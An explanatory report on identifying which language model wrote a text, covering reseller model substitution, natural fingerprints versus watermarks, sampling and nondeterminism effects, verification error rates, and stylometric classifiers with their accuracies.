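# Identifying a language model from its outputs

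## The task of naming a model from its outputs

Language model identification means using an output to work out which model produced it. Most people who buy access to models use an API, which lets a program send text to a model and receive text back. They need a way to identify the model because the only indication of which one replied is the name the seller gives.

A customer who pays a reseller for model X sends a request with "X" in the model-name field and gets back some text. Nothing in this exchange proves that X wrote it, as Bruckner (2026) points out in *One Token Is Enough*. The reseller may have passed the request on to X, or it may have used a cheaper model, an older version, or a quantized copy (the same model with its internal numbers rounded so that it runs on less hardware) and kept the difference in price. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) caught an endpoint serving Google's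 Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 187 academic papers that had used 17 unofficial resellers, and readers of those papers cannot be sure which model the results describe.

Asking a model for its name is unreliable, so better evidence has to come from habits in its outputs that nobody thought to disguise. *TRAP* (2024) reports that the open model Mixtral-8x7B, when asked, gave its name as BlenderBot, an unrelated chatbot. The paper attributes such errors to training on other models' outputs, from which a model can pick up the wrong name. A provider can also write a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the user's message, that assigns a false identity.

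### The tasks that share the word "fingerprinting"

Researchers use the word "fingerprinting" for several different tasks, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for another. Here, a fingerprint is a measurable pattern in a model's ordinary outputs that helps distinguish it from other models. A checkpoint is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers that training produces. A company can replace the checkpoint without changing the product name. An endpoint is an address where a company, called the provider, serves what it says is a given model.

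The fingerprint does not belong to the checkpoint alone. *AdaptPrint* (2026) puts this in a formula:

$$\text{fingerprint} = \phi(\text{llm}(\cdot, \text{config}), \text{input})$$

Here φ is whatever procedure turns replies into a fingerprint, and "config" covers the system prompt, the sampling settings and the prompting technique. The same weights may produce a different fingerprint if the configuration changes.

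In passive attribution, the investigator has a text but cannot question the model that wrote it. A teacher with a suspicious essay is in this position. In active probing, the investigator sends the model chosen questions and reads the replies, as the reseller's customer can. This is a large advantage, because the investigator can repeat a question to learn how often the model gives each answer.

Closed-set identification picks the source from a fixed list that is known to contain it. It always picks a model, even when every candidate fits badly. Open-set identification is harder because it must also allow the answer "none of these". Parikh reports that FLIPS, a method that prompts models for random binary sequences, identified 96% of cases in the closed setting and 90% in the open one, over 237 configured models.

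Customers need verification, a yes-or-no answer to whether an endpoint serves model X. In Bruckner's protocol, the verifier collects answers from a deployment of X that it trusts, usually the developer's own API. It then puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint, computes a distance between the two sets of answers, and accepts the claim if the distance falls below a threshold. Verification and identification can give different results for the same endpoint and both be correct. For example, a quantized copy of X may be closer to X than to any other model and still differ measurably from the official version.

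Family or lineage assignment means determining where a model comes from. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, frame it as deciding whether somebody made a suspect model from a candidate model, for instance by training the candidate further. The answers are hard to check because a model's true descent is often secret. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) takes its family labels from the names in a public model catalogue and acknowledges that these names do not record parentage. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's nearest neighbours among 94 models, but their similar answers do not prove that one descends from the other.

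Detecting change over time means comparing an endpoint with its own past, so it needs no list of candidate models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count any systematic shift in the answers as a change, whether it comes from new weights, a new system prompt or new server software. This sensitivity is useful for monitoring but would get in the way of naming a model. LLMmap, which identifies models from eight crafted queries, therefore uses queries chosen to be robust to small changes.

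All of these tasks can rely on natural fingerprints, which are patterns that nobody put there on purpose. These differ from two kinds of planted mark, text watermarks and trained-in triggers. A text watermark is a signal that the developer adds during generation, for example by nudging the model towards a secret subset of words that a detector can later count. A trained-in trigger is a secret question that the model has been trained to answer with a fixed reply. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use a cryptographic hash to choose each reply from a list of 256, train the model on the pairs, and treat two correct replies out of ten as proof of ownership. They call this fingerprinting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, class the same kind of technique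 as watermarking, because the owner has altered the model, and keep "fingerprint" for traits the model has anyway. The survey's usage is more helpful here because the reseller's customer cannot train anything into the model and can use only natural fingerprints.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

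$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The serving software then randomly draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. All later tokens depend on that draw, so two replies that first differ at the third word may have little wording in common by the thirtieth.

Temperature controls how far the probabilities lean towards the favourite. Suppose a model must name a colour and has only three tokens to choose from, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

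| Token | Logit | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 50.6% | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| green | 1 | 30.7% | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| teal | 0 | 18.6% | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Temperature changes how often the model gives each answer but not their ranking, so "blue" remains the most common answer at every setting. The model answers "teal" about once in eleven times at temperature 1, and about once in 63 at 0.5. This matters because unusual answers are often the most useful for identifying a model. If the provider has lowered the temperature, a checkpoint's answers can fail to match its own stored profile, which records how often a known model gives each answer.

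Top-p removes the least likely tokens instead of making them rarer. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. At temperature 1, "blue" and "green" together have a probability of 91%, so setting $p$ = 0.9 raises them to about 73% and 27% and removes "teal", which will then never appear however many times the question is repeated.

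Callers used to be able to set temperature and top-p, but often they no longer can. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores both, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Moonshot AI fixes both for Kimi K2.6, with top-p at 0.95. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that support for such parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. An investigator therefore often has to use the provider's settings and collect the reference answers under the same ones.

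### What an outsider can see

How much of this machinery shows from outside depends on the API, and the methods available depend on that in turn.

| Visible to the outsider | Methods it allows |
|---|---|
| Text only | Classifiers that read wording or meaning; counts of repeated short answers; statistical tests on two sets of replies |
| Log-probabilities of a few likely tokens | Direct comparison of probabilities; detection of very small changes |
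| Full logits | Recovery of some facts about the model's architecture |
| Weights | Comparison of the parameters, or of the model's internal activity on test inputs |

A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability. One reply with log-probabilities can provide information that would otherwise take many repeated questions to gather, although the values vary slightly between identical requests. Only some endpoints return them. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers, and asked for log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that replied, 164 (23%) returned them, for between 5 and 20 tokens.

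Access to log probabilities has been shrinking among the best-known closed models. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 log probabilities per position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most 5, and only in some configurations. Google removed them from its Gemini Pro models with version 3.0, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude.

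Full logits are rarer still. Researchers once reconstructed them using "logit bias", a setting that let callers raise or lower a chosen token's score, and from them calculated the length of the model's internal vectors. Most commercial providers have since restricted this method, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ellis and colleagues still estimated that length for 32 open models, with an average error of 23%, using only the log-probability of each token drawn. They also made rougher estimates of depth and total size from response times.

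A model's weights are the best evidence of its identity, when they are available. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods inspecting a model's parameters do markedly better than methods limited to its outputs, and attributes the gap to the randomness of the outputs. Randomness is a problem with a single answer, but it matters less when an investigator can ask the same question a hundred times, because the distribution of answers begins to approximate the probabilities that the API doesn't return.

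### Comparing answers and scoring the methods

Counting works for one-word answers. Longer replies almost never repeat exactly, so a common approach is to compare them by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

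Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is also 0.

A measure of similarity in meaning can't reliably tell models apart, because two unrelated models that both explain correctly why the sky is blue will score close to 1. But free text still contains information about which model wrote it. In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained embedding models further on texts labelled by source. According to Bruckner, they could then identify which of five models wrote a full chat reply 97% of the time.

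An accuracy figure such as 97% is hard to interpret without the chance rate. A blind guess among five equally common models is right 20% of the time. Parikh's method scored lower, at 92.5% with forty one-word answers, but it was choosing among 94 models, where a guess is right 1.1% of the time. The chance rate also depends on how evenly the models are spread across the options. Bruckner sorted models into 19 families with 59.5% accuracy and gives the chance rate as 18.4%, well above one in 19, because large families supply more of the models.

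Verification gives a yes-or-no answer, and its error rates depend on the threshold. Suppose three honest endpoints lie at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 from the reference, and three substitutes lie at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. A threshold of 0.35 rejects one of the three honest endpoints and accepts one of the three substitutes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates match, here 33%. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen honest endpoint is closer to the reference than a randomly chosen substitute. This is true of eight of the nine possible pairs here, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

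Bruckner achieves an equal error rate of 7.3% with his full set of questions. For the honest cases, he compared two halves of one model's answers, and for the substitutes, he compared one model with another. Many of the pairs of different models were presumably easy to tell apart. A dishonest reseller is more likely to pick a close relative of the model it advertises, so the error rate could well be higher in practice.

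Even with an equal error rate of 7.3%, a positive result needs careful interpretation where cheating is rare. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were substitutes, the test would flag about 46 of them and about 69 honest ones, so most of the flagged endpoints would be honest. An auditor can move the threshold to flag fewer honest endpoints, but the test will then miss more substitutes. An equal error rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a method, and Liu and colleagues recommend also reporting how many true claims it accepts at a fixed, low rate of false acceptance.

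## Why one model's answers differ from each other

The serving software draws every token at random, so a reply from an unknown endpoint can differ from a stored reply from a known model even when the same checkpoint produced both. Whether they differ depends largely on how long the answer is.

### The odds that an answer repeats

Suppose that at some point in an answer a model can continue in two ways, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Two separate runs agree there if both take the likelier way (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both take the other (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time. For any number of options, the probability of agreement is the sum of the squares of their probabilities.

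$$P(\text{two runs agree}) = \sum_i p_i^2$$

For the whole answer to come out the same, the runs have to agree at every such point. If 50 tokens in the answer are choices of this kind, the probability is

$$0.68^{50} \approx 0.000000004$$

or about 4 in a billion. The runs usually part early, on average at about the third choice.

Most tokens in real prose are less open than this, because grammar or an unfinished name leaves only one sensible continuation. But small chances of divergence add up over a long answer. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at each step and a single alternative has the other 1%, two runs will match throughout 37% of the time over 50 tokens, and 2% of the time over 200.

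A difference between two long sampled answers is almost no evidence that different models wrote them. An exact repeat would be suspicious, because the provider might have stored an old reply and sent it again. Bruckner checked for this by looking for questions where the answer never varied and also arrived unusually fast, and found no sign of it.

One-word answers repeat far more often. Bruckner asked trivial questions, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. For the median combination of model, question and language, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies. At that rate, two replies match at least 0.71² = 50% of the time, and 59% if the remaining replies are all the same word. The median entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, compared with 6.64 bits for an even spread over a hundred numbers. A single repeated word is still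 weak evidence of which model produced it, since it may be another model's most common answer too.

Models also differ considerably in how often they repeat themselves. For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", in most cases eight times each. Over eight tries, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 1.2 different answers on average, and Microsoft's Phi-4 gave about five. Closely related models can also differ widely. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2, which descends from it through further training, did so in only 7. The amount of variation is itself a trait of a model, but it is visible only across repeated answers to the same request.

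### Distances within a model and between models

Long answers almost never repeat, so the useful comparison is whether two answers from one model are more alike than two answers from different models. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. They took 30 answers per prompt from each model, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, and compared them on 25 measures of features such as wording, grammar and layout.

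Two of the measures compare wording. BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, counts how many of the sequences of one to four words in one text also occur in the other, and lowers the score if the first text is shorter than the other. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions.

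"The sky looks blue today" and "today the sky is blue" share four of their five words, but only one of their four word pairs ("the sky") and no run of three or more words, so BLEU is low. The longest series of words that appears in the same order in both, ignoring gaps, is "the sky blue". That is three of the five words in each sentence, so ROUGE-L is 0.6.

Qiu and colleagues subtracted each similarity from 1 to get a distance. They then averaged the distances over three sets of pairs: answers from the same model to the same prompt, answers from different models to the same prompt, and randomly paired answers, mostly to different prompts.

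| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Formulaic opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Formulaic closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

The last column is a normalised score that shows where the distance between models falls on a scale from 0, as far apart as a random pair, to 1, as close as two answers from one model:

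$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{different}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{same}}}$$

For BLEU this is (0.992 − 0.939) / (0.992 − 0.837) = 0.053 / 0.155, or 0.34.

The first column suggests that single answers are hard to match by their wording. On BLEU, two answers from the same model to the same prompt are on average 0.837 apart, where 1 would mean no shared wording. Answers from different models are only about 0.10 further apart on average. Individual pairs vary around these averages, and because the gap is so small, many pairs from the same model are probably further apart than pairs from different models.

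The embedding score of 0.905 is high mainly because random pairs are about different subjects, which puts them very far apart. It does not prove that meaning cannot separate models. Answers from different models are still 1.7 times as far apart in meaning as answers from one model, whereas the ratio for BLEU is only 1.1. Qiu and colleagues use N to rank the measures and also report the raw distances.

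*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) found much the same with other models and languages. The study drew 50 answers from each of 23 open-weight models to each of 390 prompts across 13 languages. The cosine similarity of embeddings averaged 0.857 for two answers from the same model and 0.750 for answers from different models. Two answers from the same model overlapped much less in wording. On average, only 27.5% of the four-character strings that occurred in either answer occurred in both.

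Headers, formulaic openings (such as "That's a great question") and formulaic closings (such as "I hope this helps") behave differently from overall similarity. An answer either has such a feature or lacks it, so the distance is the share of pairs in which only one answer has it. Two answers from the same model differed in whether they used headers 8% of the time, compared with 40% for answers from two different models. A model would show that 8% rate if it used headers in either 96% or 4% of its answers to a prompt.

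Much of what identifies a model in free text is thus a set of habits that a score for the whole text dilutes. This helps explain why trained classifiers can succeed where simple matching fails. One yes-or-no habit cannot identify a model among 18, but several together reduce the number of candidates. These habits may be easy to disrupt, though. Qiu and colleagues removed explicit instructions about style and format from their prompts, but most models would presumably comply if a user asked for plain text without headings.

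These habits have become more distinctive over time. Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen open-weight models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models grew further apart on 14 of 21, and the distance between models rose by 169% for formulaic closings. The researchers could not hold model size or architecture constant across the releases, so the cause is uncertain. In two open training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, many of these differences became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example answers. Later training increased some differences and reduced others.

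### When a new temperature looks like a new model

All the distances above were measured with fixed sampling settings. An outsider often doesn't know an endpoint's settings, and changing them can alter a model's answers as much as switching to a different model.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, measured how much a model's answers vary before building an identification method meant to cope with that variation. They put 100 prompts to each of 41 checkpoints at nine settings, turned every answer into an embedding, and compressed each set of 100 embeddings into a list of 128 numbers. They did this with 32 random seeds (the numbers that start off the random draws), which gave a cloud of 32 points for each checkpoint at each setting. They then fitted a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each cloud.

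To compare two distributions they used the squared Hellinger distance, which is 1 minus a measure of how much the two overlap. For a question with countable answers it is

$$H^2(p,q) = 1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

and for continuous distributions an integral replaces the sum. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

Take again the model that answers "blue", "green" or "teal". The overlap between its probabilities at temperature 1 and at temperature 0.5 is

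$$\sqrt{0.665 \times 0.867} + \sqrt{0.245 \times 0.117} + \sqrt{0.090 \times 0.016} \approx 0.967$$

so the squared distance is only about 0.03. But when the answers to several questions are independent, their overlaps multiply. A hundred questions like this one would have a joint overlap of 0.967¹⁰⁰, about 0.03, and hence a distance of about 0.97. A modest shift on each question adds up to an almost complete separation of the fingerprints.

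Hu and colleagues found distances of that size:

| Comparison | 32 seeds | 64 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, temperature 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.828 |
| Same checkpoint, temperature 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.975 | 0.952 |
| Same checkpoint, temperature 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| Two checkpoints of one family | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| Two checkpoints of different families | 0.988 | 0.976 |

On average, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a fingerprint at least as much as replacing the checkpoint with a related one. Lowering it to 0.7 changed the fingerprint about as much as switching to a model from another family.

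Two independent batches of 32 seeds, from the same checkpoint at the same setting and differing only in their random draws, were already 0.728 apart. Much of every figure in the 32-seed column is therefore noise, because 32 points are few for describing a distribution in 128 dimensions. With 64 seeds all the distances shrank, but the temperature change to 0.8 still produced a distance above the average within a family. The smaller change to 0.9 and every tested change of top-p stayed below that average. Distances within a family varied widely, from 0.913 in one family to 0.996 in another.

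An endpoint serving the claimed model at a lower temperature could be as far from the reference as a different model would be, so an auditor cannot conclude from a large distance alone that the provider has substituted another model. To account for this, Hu and colleagues store several references for each checkpoint, collected at different settings.

### Why temperature zero is no cure

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, because of how computers do arithmetic. At this setting the software doesn't choose tokens randomly but always takes the one with the highest logit, a procedure called greedy decoding.

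Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, although the numbers should sum to zero.

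A model can give different answers to the same prompt because a server processes requests in groups, called batches, whose size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which shifts a request's logits by tiny amounts. This usually has no effect, but if two tokens are almost tied for first place, the shift can swap them, and the answers then differ from that token on. Varying answers had commonly been attributed to the many parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing their work in an unpredictable order. In "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is not the cause when a model generates text. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

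*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), an article by the software company Morph, reports that the lab's test gave 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the outputs matched with "batch-invariant" software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, isolated the effect of batch invariance by switching only that feature on and off. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B judged whether documents about medical devices met a requirement, and returned a verdict, a reason and supporting quotations. Eight senders submitted prompts at the same time. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs were identical to those from prompts sent one by one. With it off, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, but the verdict varied on only 5. Short answers therefore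 still vary less at temperature zero, because they contain fewer places where a near-tie can occur.

Batch invariance made Suzuki's run 18% slower, and it guarantees the same output only on the same kind of hardware. When Suzuki moved a larger set of assessments to a different kind of graphics chip, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical prompts. Two honest providers running the same model on different hardware can therefore give different answers to the same prompt, even if each provider's own answer never changes.

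Bruckner's greedy one-word answers are consistent with this. For 90.4% of the combinations of model, question and language, a single provider's replies were all the same. The figure fell to 84.5% when Bruckner pooled the providers, because some deployments of the same model gave different answers from each other, though each deployment repeated its own. Bruckner asked each question only three times at this setting, so both figures probably overstate the stability. A model that gives one alternative answer a tenth of the time would still give three identical replies in 73% of such checks.

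Requesting temperature zero may also have no effect. Parikh repeated the census at temperature zero and concluded that 47 of 105 routes (the paths through which models are available) did not apply the setting, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Parikh inferred this from the answers, counting a route as applying the setting if the number of different answers, divided by the number of runs, fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. This test is difficult to pass for models whose answers already barely vary. Claude Opus 4.5, with its 1.2 different answers in eight, could hardly have passed even if the setting had been applied.

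Suzuki's tests of 14 commercial deployments also found variation in newer models. Eight deployments from OpenAI and Anthropic rejected a temperature of zero, and their full outputs varied on all 70 prompts. Four from Google accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it.

The remaining two deployments were both Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted the temperature-zero setting. Its full output varied on 31 prompts through Anthropic's API and on only 2 through Amazon's Bedrock service. Long outputs would almost never be as consistent as Bedrock's under ordinary sampling, so temperature zero seems to take effect for this model on at least one route, despite Parikh's count. Because results can differ this much between routes, an auditor needs to check the route as well as the model.

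Reducing hidden reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer, did not help limit the variation either. Suzuki set reasoning to the lowest level on the eight deployments that allow it, and in seven of them the verdict then varied on more prompts than before.

Where temperature zero does work, it removes useful evidence, because it shows only the model's most likely answer and not how often the model would have given others. In Parikh's census of 105 models, WizardLM-2's answers were the fifth most unusual at temperature 1 but the most conventional at temperature zero.

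A model's answers can also change from one day to the next. Suzuki sent every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days. Within each day, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs of every prompt. Between the two days, however, one verdict changed on one of Google's two services and two changed on the other, although the model's name stayed the same. The probability that two full outputs differed was between 0.01 and 0.09 within a day and between 0.18 and 0.52 across days. Suzuki could observe the service only from outside and does not attribute the change to a cause, so it could have come from new hardware, software or weights. An auditor who compares today's answers with a reference from last week may mistake such a change for a substitution. Querying the trusted deployment and the suspect endpoint at the same time reduces this risk.

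## Identification from wording and style

In passive attribution, the investigator compares the unidentified text with texts from known models. The usual tool is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones into categories.

### From texts to a classifier

The investigator sends the same prompts to every candidate model and labels each answer with its source. Otherwise, a classifier could tell the models apart by subject instead of style. If only one model had written about cooking, the word "oven" would appear to identify it.

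Software then turns each answer into counts of words, characters and parts of speech, both singly and in short sequences called n-grams. In "Here is a short list", the word pairs include "here is" and "a short", the three-character sequences include "her" and "ere", and the parts of speech are adverb, verb, article, adjective and noun, in that order. "A short list" and "an old house" share no words but have the same sequence of parts of speech, so counts of parts of speech depend less on the subject than word counts do.

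Some sequences are typical of one model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compared 19 models by how much more often each used a sequence than the others did. Llama 3.3 70B stood out for numbered headings such as "Step 2", and Qwen3 8B for short sentences such as "Let me think."

Common words would dominate raw counts, so investigators often reweight them with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). If tf is the number of times a term occurs in a text, $N$ the number of texts, and df the number of texts that contain the term, the score is

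$$\text{tf} \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}}$$

Suppose "certainly" occurs in 50 of 1,000 texts. Its multiplier is ln(1,000/50), or 3.0, so a text that uses it twice scores 6.0. "The" occurs in all 1,000 texts, so it scores 0 however often a text uses it, because ln 1 = 0. Models differ even in how often they write "the", so a score of 0 would discard useful evidence. Common software therefore adds 1 to the logarithm.

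The investigator trains the classifier on most of the labelled texts and tests it on the rest. The test texts should answer different prompts from the training texts, because otherwise the classifier might do well because of patterns specific to those prompts. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives every feature a weight for each candidate model, adds up the weighted feature values for each model, and converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function.

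### Why small differences add up

Suppose a habit appears in 55% of model A's texts and 45% of model B's. An investigator who goes by this habit alone will be right 55% of the time. With 100 independent habits like it, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right about 98% of the time. In general, the evidence for A over B is a sum over all the features $x_i$ of the text:

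$$S = \sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}$$

Here each habit adds 0.20 to the total if present and subtracts 0.20 if absent, and a positive total favours A. Real habits overlap (a model that writes many lists also writes many colons), so they provide less evidence than independent habits would.

Comparing two single answers misses most of this evidence because it counts every shared word equally, including the many that the prompt requires. A classifier gives most weight to features that differ between models. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on the same five chat models in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. Two answers to the same prompt had an average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.41 when they came from one model and 0.26 when they came from different models. The classifier identified the source of a single answer 97.1% of the time.

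### How well classifiers do

Simple features can be enough to identify a text's source when there are few candidates. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, used n-grams of words, characters and parts of speech with gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The paper's 2024 preprint reports F1 scores from two tests, each with three possible sources and texts of roughly 300 to 500 words. F1 combines the share of a source's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that source that are right. It averaged 0.94 for human writers, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, and 0.91 for human writers, ChatGPT and Claude.

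Sun and colleagues used more models and far more text. The five chat models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model and used 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They fine-tuned the embedding model LLM2vec, giving it only the first 512 tokens of each answer.

They also tested four smaller open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time for the "instruct" versions, which developers trained to follow instructions, and 87.3% for the "base" versions, which lack that training. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The instruct models used greedy decoding and the base models did not, so the difference in training may not explain the whole gap.

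*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from eight families: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each model answered 799 prompts once, at temperature 1. Logistic regression on all the features together identified the correct model 81.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

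Free text can therefore identify a model well, but these tests had favourable conditions. Most of the texts were full-length replies, the true source was always among the candidates, which came from different model families, and the classifier had trained on other answers from the same models. Accuracy falls, sometimes sharply, when one of these conditions does not hold.

### Which features identify a model

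Sun and colleagues altered the texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Five chat models | Four instruct models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, with words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, with letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
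| Formatting only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Word choice accounts for much of the classifier's accuracy, which was still 88.9% when the words were shuffled. Logistic regression on TF-IDF scores for single words and word pairs reached 85.5% on the chat models. The phrases with the largest weights were mostly connecting ones: "such as", "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Claude also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" less often than the other models.

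Formatting alone identifies the model with 73.1% accuracy, but most of the other evidence remains when a user asks for plain text. When Sun and colleagues told the instruct models to write plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

Modarres and colleagues compared layout, style, word and embedding features. The layout features are 25 counts of things such as length, headings, punctuation and repetition. The style features combine measures of vocabulary with sequences of parts of speech. The word features are TF-IDF scores for words and character sequences, and the embeddings come from an OpenAI model that the researchers did not train further.

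| Text | Layout | Style | Words | Embedding | All four | Centred embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Beginning and end trimmed | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% | 74.4% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% | 69.4% |
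| Full paraphrase | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% | 75.2% |
| Full paraphrase, with capitals, punctuation and formatting removed and ends trimmed | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 59.4% |

Words alone do nearly as well as all four types together, so the types largely repeat the same evidence. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, found a similar overlap. They added 26 measures of style to a classifier that already used the predictability of each token, measured with other language models. The gain was no larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

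The last column of the table is the embedding of an answer minus the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt:

$$e'_m = e_m - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} e_k$$

An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, which is the same for all eight answers. Subtracting their average embedding removes much of this shared content and raises accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%. The method requires an answer from every candidate to the same prompt, so a teacher who doesn't know what prompt produced an essay can't use it.

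### Rewriting the text

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy with all four types of feature from 81.4% to 71.9%. Removing the surface features as well reduced it to 55.9%, still more than four times the chance rate. GPT-4o mini did the paraphrasing and was told to keep the content, tone and broad organisation, which probably explains why layout features survived so well.

Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing and translation reduced their classifier's accuracy only slightly, but they had trained the classifier on texts rewritten in the same way. The result shows that a rewritten text still contains evidence of its source. However, an investigator usually doesn't know whether anyone has rewritten a text, or with which model, and so can't prepare matching training texts.

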